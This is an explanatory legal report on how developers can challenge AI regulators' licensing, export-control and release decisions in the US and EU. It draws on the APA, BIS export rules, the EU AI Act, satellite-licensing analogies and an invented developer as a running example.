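# External review of AI regulators' licensing, export and release decisions

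## Decisions about AI models and the ways to challenge them

External review of an AI regulator's decision means that a court or tribunal outside the regulator's control hears a challenge to it. Such review is routine in older licensed industries, where a bank or drug company that loses its licence can usually go to court, but it is new for AI. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law or bill has its own definition of them. Before June 2026, the US government had never used export controls to cut off foreign access to such a model, as the international law firm HSF Kramer noted that month.

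A developer that cannot contest an order has no protection against an official who misreads a test result or dislikes the company. But a judge who suspends a justified order may leave a dangerous model running until the case ends. Most rules on review reduce one of these risks by increasing the other.

### Licensing, export and release

A licensing decision grants, refuses or withdraws permission to carry out an activity. The licence may cover a developer, a particular model or an outside evaluator, and evaluators provide the clearest American example so far. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two California laws of September 2026. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out certain AI audits in the state without registering with a state agency. These audits check the controls that a company needs to comply with state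 law. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for a confirmed violation. It will also run a voluntary upper tier of "independent verification organizations", and it has until May 2027 to publish its procedures for suspending or ending that status. Developers do not need an audit to do business in California, so these laws license auditors rather than models. But an auditor that loses its registration can no longer do this work in the state, so it has as much reason as a developer to want a hearing.

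Export decisions determine whether someone abroad, or a foreign national inside the country, may have a technology. For example, officials might tell a developer that it needs a licence before a bank in Toronto can use its model, and then refuse the licence. US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so a developer with foreign engineers in its Texas office may need a licence to share such technology with them.

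A release decision allows, restricts, suspends or blocks the deployment or use of a model, or sets conditions on it. OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 shows how informal such a decision can be. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but on 26 June it offered a preview to a small group of partners instead and said publicly that the US government had asked for this. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events, and its account includes no licence, statute or formal order.

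Licensing, export and release decisions can overlap in their effects. When the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not separate foreign users from American ones and switched the models off for everyone, so the export decision had the effect of a release decision. The legal label still matters because the statute behind a decision largely determines which court, if any, may hear a challenge.

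### The ladder of challenge

In an invented example, a country requires a licence to release a frontier model, and a developer called Larkspur applies for one. The regulator refuses because its testers got the model to write working attack code in 6 out of 100 trials, and the published limit is 5. Larkspur replies that the testers used an old version of the model, and that the safeguards on the current version reduce the figure to 2.

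The lowest level of challenge is an internal appeal, which asks the regulator, or an official above the original decision-maker, to reconsider. The official could reverse the refusal quickly, ordering a new test on the right version and granting the licence within days. But the official works for the same institution, answers to the same minister, and may have approved the refusal. An internal appeal is probably Larkspur's best remedy if the refusal was a mistake, but if it resulted from political pressure, the appeal goes back to the source of that pressure.

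The next option is a specialist tribunal, a standing body outside the regulator whose members know the field. Many countries have one for tax or competition cases. An AI tribunal could question the testers and Larkspur's engineers and establish which version the testers ran, which an ordinary judge might struggle to do. Some tribunals can only cancel a decision, while others can replace it, depending on the statute that created them.

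In judicial review, a court checks whether a decision was lawful, reasoned and fairly made, but does not remake it. The judge would ask whether the licensing law allowed a limit of 5 successful attacks in 100, whether Larkspur had a chance to answer the test result, and whether the regulator explained its reliance on the old version. If the regulator had not explained that reliance, the court could cancel the refusal and send the application back, but Larkspur would still have no licence. The regulator might then test the current version, find 7 successful attacks in 100, and lawfully refuse the licence again.

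Merits review goes furthest, because the reviewer considers afresh whether the decision was right and can substitute another. The reviewer could study the new results, accept the figure of 2, and grant the licence, perhaps for business customers only. It could also conclude that the regulator had underestimated the danger and uphold the refusal on stronger grounds. Either way, somebody other than the regulator judges how much risk the public should bear, which is the main reason developers favour merits review and regulators object to it.

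The ladder image is slightly misleading because it mixes a type of body, the tribunal, with two types of review, judicial review and merits review. A legislature can assign either type of review to a tribunal or an ordinary court, and it can leave out any rung.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets the default rules for how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Three of its concepts come up in almost every dispute over an AI order.

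Under the APA, courts usually review only final agency action, meaning a completed, binding decision. Larkspur could sue over the refusal, but probably not over the earlier test report or an official's informal advice to wait.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act's arbitrary-and-capricious standard, a court upholds an agency's decision if the agency considered the relevant matters and gave a rational explanation. A judge who would have licensed Larkspur's model must still uphold the refusal if the regulator's explanation is rational.

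A stay suspends an order while the court decides the challenge. Before granting one, judges weigh the challenger's chance of winning against the harm that granting or refusing it would do in the meantime. A stay would be of little use to Larkspur, because suspending a refusal does not produce a licence. But a company ordered to switch off a running model may care more about the stay than about the final judgment.

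### Who holds these powers in December 2026

No general US statute requires a licence to build or release an AI model, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls on civilian technology with military uses. BIS can send a single company an is-informed letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for specified exports. The department also houses the small federal centre that tests AI models. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under those rules, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

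The federal testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, makes no release decisions, though its findings are the kind of evidence such decisions might rest on. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, an Associated Press report in Spanish from November 2026, describes a unit with 10 million dollars a year, no permanent head, and no recent published research. Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. If that arrangement lasts, a developer contesting a test result may find it hard to show which parts of the result were technical and which were political.

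President Trump set the present federal approach in his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told several departments to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The same departments had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

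Those 30 days come before the early release to partners, not necessarily before the public launch. The order does not limit how long the partner stage may last.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permission requirement for new models. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. This is standard wording in executive orders, and it does not stop a company from suing under other law, such as the APA or the Constitution. But a developer could not go to court merely because officials had kept its model for 45 days. The order also provides no internal appeal for a developer that thinks the NSA director has wrongly classed its model as covered. The benchmark behind that judgement is secret, although officials may share assessments with developers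 "as appropriate".

The framework remains unpublished. In August an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued to get it under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen (2026) presented the case on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

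The suit has produced an index of records but none of their text. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which cites the letter that Protect Democracy posted. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office invoked exemptions for classified information, material protected by another statute, and internal deliberation. Bot Mutiny is a little-known blog, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority, which a court hearing a challenge would want to know first. Companies that met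 officials in August may know the framework's terms, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials are following them.

Critics doubt that these arrangements are voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now runs a licensing system in all but name. Its case rests largely on timing. The June executive order disclaimed licensing, the export controls on Anthropic followed ten days later, and two weeks after that OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6. The dates are well established, and OpenAI itself announced the government's request. It is a plausible inference, but still an inference, that OpenAI agreed because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic. HSF Kramer's lawyers, who advise companies and have less of a political stake, see the incentives similarly. They write that a framework can be voluntary on its face while the threat of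 sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out. The Center accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to attach disclosure and access to the courts to any such power.

The informality is the larger problem for external review. When an agency refuses a licence, the company can sue because the refusal is final agency action. An official's request for a delay is probably not final agency action, so a company that agrees to one has little to challenge in court. It could try to prove that the request was an order backed by a threat, but it would need evidence of the threat and would have to sue the people whose goodwill it needs for its next model.

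The administration has since added more voluntary commitments. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord at the White House, promising internal controls, an internal safety team, an independent external auditor and a board oversight committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump called such promises "morally binding". The Super Intelligence Force, announced on 4 October, is a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Senator Mark Warner said at the time that nobody yet knew what authority its leader would have, or whether the job would include reviewing models. On 3 December the force met the signatories, who agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in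 place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses those dates breaks a promise but does not receive a decision it could appeal.

Congress has passed no law that changes this. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described federal guardrails as work for the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Trump remains hostile to anything that might slow the industry, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. A narrower measure may come sooner. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter controls on AI chip exports to the year-end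 defence bill. That would add to the government's export powers but would not create a licence for models.

The proposals before Congress go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones: the MONITOR Act, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would license models by requiring approval before release, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the administration's present practice. That might help a developer who wants to fight a refusal, since a court can review a formal refusal. How much it would help depends on who may contest what, before whom, how soon, and with what evidence. These details receive far less attention than the power to block.

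## Which decisions developers should be able to challenge

A regulator takes many steps before it blocks a model. If developers could challenge every step in court, a rich one could stall an inquiry for years. But if they had to wait until the end, the damage might be beyond repair by the time a court heard the case. Four questions help to sort the decisions developers should be able to challenge immediately from those where review can wait.

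- Does the decision bind the developer? An order to switch off a model does. A critical test report does not, even if an order is likely to follow.
- Does it target a single developer? Rivals share the cost of a general rule and can lobby against it together. An order against one company gives a hostile official far more room to settle a score.
- Can anyone undo the loss later? A government can repay a fine with interest, but it cannot bring back customers who left during a six-month ban.
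- Does it turn on facts an outsider can check? A judge can find out which version of a model the testers ran. How much risk of cyberattack a country should tolerate is a much harder question for a court.

Whether a decision rests on evidence or judgement should probably affect how closely a court reviews it, but not whether the court can review it. Otherwise a regulator could escape review by basing its decisions on judgement instead of evidence. The public can also suffer losses that can't be undone, since nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are on the internet. That is a good reason for courts to be slow to suspend an order, but they can still hear the challenge.

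| Decision | Binds? | Targets one developer? | Can anyone undo the loss? | Checkable facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, revoking or conditioning a licence | Yes | Yes | In part | Often |
| Classifying a model as covered | Only if duties follow | Usually | Mostly | Yes, if the criteria are public |
| Blocking or suspending a model | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes, but the evidence may be secret |
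| Refusing to lift a block | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Often |
| Failing to decide | In effect, if a licence is compulsory | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Setting a general rule or threshold | Yes | No | It varies | In part |
| Requesting information | If refusal carries a penalty | Yes | Not once secrets leak | Mostly |
| Opening an investigation | No | Yes | Mostly | Not yet |

### The case for and against each

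The case for review is easiest to make for licence refusals and revocations. Both stop a specific company from doing business, and both usually rest on test results that others can reproduce. Revocation is harsher because the developer already has customers and has spent money relying on the licence. Regulators can object that a refused applicant may apply again, and that giving evidence takes testers away from testing models for weeks. These are fair reasons to keep proceedings short, but they only weakly support denying review altogether.

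Developers should be able to challenge licence conditions as well as refusals. Otherwise, a regulator could avoid review by attaching conditions instead of refusing. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer with the disputed cyberattack results, gets its licence on condition that every customer first passes a four-month background check. Few customers would wait, so the condition could have much the same effect as a refusal. But a developer might also accept a licence and then use legal challenges to remove its safeguards one at a time. A reviewer can prevent this by letting the regulator reconsider the whole licence whenever a condition is struck down.

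Classification matters because all the other decisions may depend on it, and a published threshold makes it easy to check. But a label with no duties attached does a developer little harm, and a court that reviewed it early would have to guess at its consequences. Review makes most sense once the label brings obligations, which the "covered" label in the June 2026 executive order, as written, does not.

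Of the decisions listed, blocks and suspensions most warrant review. Regulators also have the strongest reasons to resist review of these orders, because they may rest on secret intelligence and a few weeks of delay could be dangerous. These objections mostly concern timing and evidence, and a legislature can meet them by leaving the order in force while a court considers it.

Legislators can easily overlook the refusal to lift a block. An order that was justified when issued may stop being justified, for instance if Larkspur fixes the flaw in the fifth month. If the law allows a challenge only to the original order, and only within 30 days, Larkspur cannot use its new evidence to challenge the block. If refusals can be challenged, however, a developer might reapply every week. Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act addresses this problem for models that the Commission has designated as posing systemic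 risk by making the provider wait six months before requesting a reassessment. That interval may suit a classification, but it is very long for a company whose only model is off the market.

Developers should also be able to challenge a regulator's failure to decide, because a regulator that never answers an application never issues a refusal for a court to review. This failure is easy to prove, since the court only has to check a date. But deadlines may push officials to approve a model they have not finished testing, or to refuse it to be safe. For that reason, the usual remedy is an order to decide, not an order to approve. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act already lets courts compel action that an agency has unreasonably delayed, but courts often tolerate long waits when the statute sets no fixed deadline.

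General rules are different because they apply to everyone and involve more policy, but they can still be wrong. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the EU's computing-power threshold for systemic risk dated from 2023, that tens of models would soon exceed it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. If one company could suspend such a threshold, it would suspend it for all its rivals too. A sensible compromise is to let a developer challenge the rule when a regulator applies it to that developer. US courts sometimes allow earlier challenges. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before anyone enforced it, because they had to pay for new labels at once or risk penalties.

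Some requests for information are significant enough that developers should be able to challenge them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the European Commission's procedural rules for general-purpose models, lets the Commission demand source code, model weights and access to the computers that host a model. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators did. A leak of the weights would be permanent, so a developer should be able to ask a court to narrow such a demand or require better security. It should not be able to withhold everything while the court decides, because a developer with something to hide would gain most from delay.

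Developers have the weakest case for challenging a decision to open an investigation. The decision may hurt a company's reputation or share price, but it imposes no duty, and the regulator has not yet made any factual findings for a reviewer to check. A developer that suspects harassment can use the history of investigations as evidence when it challenges the final order.

### Satellite licences: six appealable actions

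The US Commerce Department, which applied the June export controls to Anthropic's models, also licenses private imaging satellites. These have civilian and military uses, as frontier models do, and the Departments of Defense and State influence the terms. The official code, in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), contains an unusually clear list of what a company may appeal. Section 960.18 of title 15 covers six actions:

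1. denying a licence;
2. placing a satellite system in a tier;
3. missing the deadline for a decision on a licence or a requested change to one;
4. imposing a licence condition;
5. refusing a change that the licensee asked for;
6. replacing or ending an older licence when the present rules took effect in 2020.

To win an appeal, the company must show either that the action was arbitrary, capricious or contrary to law, or that it rested on a clear factual error. It has 21 days to file. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary of Commerce hears both sides and recommends an outcome, and the Secretary then decides, so this first stage is internal despite the formal hearing. The Secretary's ruling is a final agency action, which the company can challenge in court under the APA. The appeal provisions do not suspend a disputed condition in the meantime.

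The US licensing tiers for satellites are a good model for classification because an appellant can contest them with evidence such as a competitor's catalogue. A satellite falls into Tier 1 if sources outside the US licensing system, such as foreign companies, already offer substantially the same images, Tier 2 if only US licensees do, and Tier 3 if nobody does. An AI developer has no comparable way to contest a classification based on the secret cyber benchmark behind the June executive order.

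The rule on missed deadlines is bolder, and AI legislators should be wary of copying it. The Secretary has 60 days to decide on a complete application. After that, the applicant can ask for the licence, and the Secretary must grant it within three days unless both sides agree to more time or specific, credible evidence shows that the applicant will break the rules. This works because the Secretary is deciding whether the company will comply, and standard conditions deal with most of the danger. An AI regulator may be deciding whether the model itself is safe. Missing a deadline does not make the model safer, so a right to a prompt decision would suit AI better than a near-automatic licence.

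The list of six omits revocation for misconduct because the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act requires the Secretary to ask a federal court to suspend or terminate a licence. A more worrying omission is "limited-operations directives", which make Tier 2 and Tier 3 operators temporarily stop collecting or distributing images on security or foreign-policy grounds. These directives resemble an order to suspend an AI model.

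The final paragraph of section 960.18 also bars any appeal to the extent that it involves "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions". The phrase "to the extent" means that an appeal could be barred on one point but allowed on another. A company could presumably still argue that officials had overlooked a foreign satellite with the same resolution, even if it could not contest the military's view of the threat.

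The bar is probably worst for the most advanced systems. For Tier 3 satellites, the Secretaries of Defense and State decide whether extra temporary conditions are necessary. The Secretary of Commerce must accept their findings as final, including on whether the risk is specific and compelling and whether a less restrictive measure would do. Frontier models are by definition closest to Tier 3, so the same wording in an AI law could prevent developers from appealing the decisions they care about most. A court may still be able to check whether the bar applied, because the Secretary of Commerce's refusal to accept an appeal is itself a final agency action. Broader exclusions for security-related decisions, discussed later, can prevent even that review.

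### The EU route

In the EU, a developer's right to challenge decisions comes more from the treaties than from the AI Act. Recital 169 of the Act confirms that the EU's courts can review all Commission decisions made under it. A company first brings an action for annulment in the General Court under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It must do so within two months of being notified of the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law only, again within two months and ten days, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026).

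It is less obvious which measures count as decisions. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or reduce a systemic risk. But under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court of the European Union restated that a company can challenge a measure if it has binding legal effects that distinctly change the company's legal position. Judges look at the measure's substance, whatever its form. A request to withdraw a model, backed by a large fine, very likely meets this test, although no court has yet ruled on an Article 93 request. A cautious developer would sue within two months of the request rather than wait for the fine, because EU courts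 generally treat an unchallenged binding decision as settled.

Apple's own case shows that a court may refuse to hear a challenge brought before the regulator has imposed any obligation. The dispute arose under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. The Commission classed iMessage as a type of messaging service that the Act can cover, investigated it, and left it off the list of services subject to those duties. Apple still asked the General Court to annul the classification. The court refused to consider the challenge, whether it was directed at the classification, the opening of the investigation or its closure, because none of these had imposed an obligation. Apple objected that this left it without a remedy. The judges replied that the right to a court is not absolute, and that the Commission would have to assess iMessage afresh in any later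 review.

That result matches the first of the four tests, and it helps AI developers more than it hurts them. Classification as a model with systemic risk brings duties under the AI Act, such as testing and reporting serious incidents, but a provider can first argue to the Commission, under Article 52, that its model does not belong in the category. If the Commission rejects those arguments, the provider should be able to challenge the rejection. Such challenges can succeed. The General Court annulled Meta's designation under the Digital Markets Act for Marketplace but upheld it for Messenger, as Bion reports in *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*.

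A developer can also challenge a general rule in such a case, but only if the decision rests on that rule or has a direct legal connection with it. Apple failed here too, because in challenging its designation it attacked an obligation that applied only afterwards. By the same logic, a developer contesting a systemic-risk classification could probably challenge the computing-power threshold, but not the testing duties that follow from the classification.

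Under Article 278 of the treaty, a measure stays in force after a company files a case unless a judge suspends it. To get a suspension, the company must show an arguable case and serious harm that money could not later repair. Ordinary lost revenue rarely counts as such harm. Apple was designated in September 2023 and its duties began in March 2024, but the judgment came only in July 2026. An AI model withdrawn for that long would be obsolete by the time its developer won.

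The court can review fines more fully than orders to withdraw a model. Under Article 101 it may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, which is in effect merits review of the penalty, but it can only annul a withdrawal order or leave it standing. If the aim is to protect companies from irreversible losses, withdrawal orders should get the fuller review, although the current limit keeps judges from deciding which models are safe enough to sell. A developer also cannot use a lawsuit to run out the five-year limit for imposing a fine, because that limit is suspended while the case is pending.

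Under a faster power added by its July 2026 regulation, the European Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It must find an apparent breach of the AI Act and a risk of serious damage. The Commission must act by decision, so the developer can plainly challenge the order. The developer might also challenge the regulation itself, because the Act authorised only detailed arrangements and safeguards for evaluations and fine proceedings, and a power to block models arguably goes further. The Commission could answer that Article 93 of the Act already lets it restrict a model.

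These powers are so new that nobody seems to have tested them in court. The AI Office began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act that July and gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising certain AI systems, but the Commission's updated text marks no change to Articles 93 or 101. By early December, no annulment case against a decision on a general-purpose model was publicly known. The nearest example is *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which Elon Musk's company filed in February over a fine under the Digital Services Act.

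### Pressure without an order

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 fails the first test, because no legal order required it. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, had asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported the next day.

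OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. But Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". If the memo was accurate, officials were making something close to 20 separate licensing decisions, with no application form, published criteria or written reasons.

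Some informal government pressure can be challenged in US courts. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of censorship. Publishers brought the case, although the commission had sent its notices to the distributors.

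The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). According to the NRA, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress speech. To decide whether an official made such a threat, courts consider the official's wording and authority, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

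A challenge to the GPT-5.6 request could point to the recent export controls on Anthropic. The two White House offices do not run export controls, but that would not matter much, since the Rhode Island commission could not prosecute anyone either. However, the evidence of an actual threat is thin. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, yet presented the limited preview as the best path to a wider launch. It also cited its own uncertainty about the model's cyber capabilities as a reason for a phased release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

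A more basic limit is that *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and US courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model is speech. Even if it is, officials worried about hacking could say they wanted to restrict a capability, not a message. A developer's claim would be much stronger if officials had demanded changes to a model's political answers. If the request was purely technical, the developer would have to argue that it was in effect an unlawful order, and would then face the requirement of final agency action.

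Remedies are also weak. The administration cleared the broad launch 12 days after the preview began, far sooner than most courts would have ruled. Damages are uncertain because a federal appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violate clearly established law.

Congress could close part of this gap by requiring officials to put any request for a delay in writing, with reasons, and by making any request that lasts more than, say, 30 days reviewable. Some developers might dislike the formality, since they may prefer a quiet two-week pause to a public dispute. Officials might also skip the request and issue an order, but the developer could at least challenge that order in court.

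### Customers, rivals and people at risk

Other people may have reasons to sue when the developer does not. To sue in US federal court, they need standing, which means a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a judgment could remedy. A customer that loses access to a model has a plausible injury, and one customer, Legion, sued over the June export order. Causation is harder to prove when the government applies informal pressure. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people who blamed government pressure for the removal of social media posts lacked standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing them. A customer excluded from GPT-5.6 would face the same difficulty, given OpenAI's stated reasons for a phased release.

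Favouritism would be a stronger ground for a challenge. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of officials approving early access for the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee. An organisation that could prove it lost access because of its politics would have a concrete injury and a strong constitutional claim.

People who fear a release have much less chance of getting a court to review it. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed an abortion drug had no standing to challenge the regulator's relaxed rules for it, because the injuries they predicted were too remote. Someone who fears that a newly licensed model will help attackers shut down a hospital would probably also lack standing until the danger was specific and imminent. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts usually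 presume that they cannot review a regulator's choice not to enforce the law.

EU law is also strict about who can challenge a Commission decision. Anyone the decision was not addressed to must normally show that it concerns them directly and individually. But outsiders can take part in other ways. In the Apple case, the Free Software Foundation Europe and the Coalition for App Fairness joined the proceedings to support the Commission. Under the AI Act, a company that builds products on somebody else's model can complain to the AI Office. If the complaint led to proceedings for a fine, the Commission must hear the complainant before ending those proceedings without a fine.

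These rules bias regulators toward approval, because a regulator that blocks a model can expect the developer to sue, while one that wrongly approves a model will rarely be sued. Letting any worried citizen sue would correct the bias but do too much harm, because competitors could pose as worried citizens to delay each other's launches. A right to submit evidence and join a developer's case, as in the EU, would do much less harm, but it does not help when no one with standing wants to contest an approval. A legislature could address those cases by giving a public body, such as a state attorney general, the right to challenge approvals.

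## Export licensing and its exemption from court review

Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act since 1949. As a result, a developer that loses an appeal over an export licence inside the Commerce Department generally cannot go to court under the Act, although a satellite company that loses its appeal in the same department can. The exemption makes the power behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models one of the hardest to challenge.

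### From application to refusal

Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence before Larkspur can provide its model to a bank in Toronto. *Part 750* gives BIS nine days after registering the application to ask for missing information, approve it, announce that it intends to refuse, or refer it to other departments. BIS would almost certainly refer an application for a frontier model. Defense, Energy and State can review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite the legal basis for it. If a department misses the deadline, BIS assumes it has no objection.

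When departments disagree, an interagency committee takes up the dispute, and the applicant may present information to it in person. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to a second committee, then to a board chaired by the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. If the Pentagon loses the dispute over the Toronto bank, it can therefore appeal up to three times, but Larkspur cannot use this route.

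BIS should settle each application, or send it to the President, within 90 days. But the 90-day count can pause while BIS waits for the applicant's answers, checks the foreign customer or consults another government, so the wait may be much longer.

If BIS intends to refuse an application, it sends a letter giving the legal basis, any changes that might lead to approval, and the name of an official to talk to. It must also explain the specific considerations behind the refusal, but only as far as national security and foreign policy permit. If Larkspur's letter is dated 1 March, the company has until 21 March to respond. Unless BIS tells it otherwise by 15 April, the refusal becomes final that day without further notice. BIS can also change, suspend or revoke any existing licence without notice.

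### What section 4821 removes

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute behind these rules. Its licensing section, in the U.S. Code (2023), requires prompt decisions and openness with applicants about the reason for a refusal. But a later section, the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure*, removes the usual means of enforcing those duties. It exempts functions under the Act from two parts of the APA:

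- **Procedure (sections 551 and 553 to 559).** These sections make agencies invite public comment on new rules, govern formal hearings, and normally require a warning before an agency withdraws a licence.
- **Court review (sections 701 to 706).** These let an injured company sue, let a judge order an agency to stop delaying, and contain the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

Because section 4821 exempts export licensing from the APA's judicial review provisions, Larkspur could not use the APA to ask a court to cancel a refusal on the ground that the testers had used an old version of its model. Section 4821 leaves section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, in place, so Larkspur could still request the test records, but the government could withhold any that were classified.

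The exemption has two exceptions, both for penalties. Section 4819(c)(2) requires notice and a formal hearing before the government imposes a civil penalty for breaking the export rules. Section 4843(c) requires the same for penalties under the anti-boycott rules, which stop American companies from joining certain foreign boycotts of friendly countries. The Act also provides judicial review of anti-boycott penalties, as the House Financial Services Committee (2018) noted in its report on an earlier version of the bill.

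Neither exception helps a company that BIS has denied a license. A developer that violates an export restriction gets a hearing before it is fined, so it has more procedural rights than one that obeys, though violations can also be crimes. Despite the exemption, courts can still hear claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers, but these claims are much narrower than an ordinary APA claim.

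### The appeal to the Under Secretary

The remaining recourse is an internal appeal under *Part 756* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action may ask the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, to reconsider it. The wording is not limited to licence applicants, so the Toronto bank could perhaps appeal too.

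Four types of action fall outside the procedure:

- issuing, amending or revoking a regulation, although anyone can ask BIS for a change at any time;
- most enforcement measures, such as fines and orders denying export privileges;
- decisions on requests to remove or modify an entry on three lists of restricted foreign parties, of which the Entity List is the best known;
- decisions on whether exporters can use a particular licence exemption for certain finished military goods.

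Licence refusals are not excluded, and neither are is-informed letters. But BIS could avoid an appeal by writing the same restriction as a regulation.

The appeal must reach the Under Secretary within 45 days of the date on the written notice, but the licensing rules give an applicant 45 days from the date the refusal becomes final. Larkspur's only notice is dated 1 March, so under a literal reading of the first rule, its time to appeal would run out on 15 April, the day the refusal took effect. The licensing rules are more specific and presumably prevail, which would give Larkspur until 30 May, but a cautious company would not wait that long.

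Larkspur must submit a full written statement explaining how the refusal harms it and why the Under Secretary should reverse or change it. It can request an informal hearing when it files, but the Under Secretary may refuse. At a hearing, Larkspur may discuss only material it has already submitted or the department has made available. The Under Secretary can limit the hearing's length and the number of people attending, and nobody makes a transcript unless Larkspur pays for one or the Under Secretary sees good reason to have one.

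The Under Secretary may then consult anyone and consider any other information. The rules do not require BIS to show Larkspur this material. The Under Secretary must give a written decision, with reasons, "within a reasonable time". *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations* (Pinkert and Blanford 2001) explains that, under the 1979 export statute, applicants could sue to make the department act on a licence application once they had petitioned the Secretary. The 2018 Act appears to contain no such right, so applicants apparently cannot ask a court to enforce the time limit.

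Meanwhile, the original action stays in force unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. This makes little difference when BIS has refused a licence, but if BIS had revoked an existing one, Larkspur would have to ask the head of that same agency for temporary relief.

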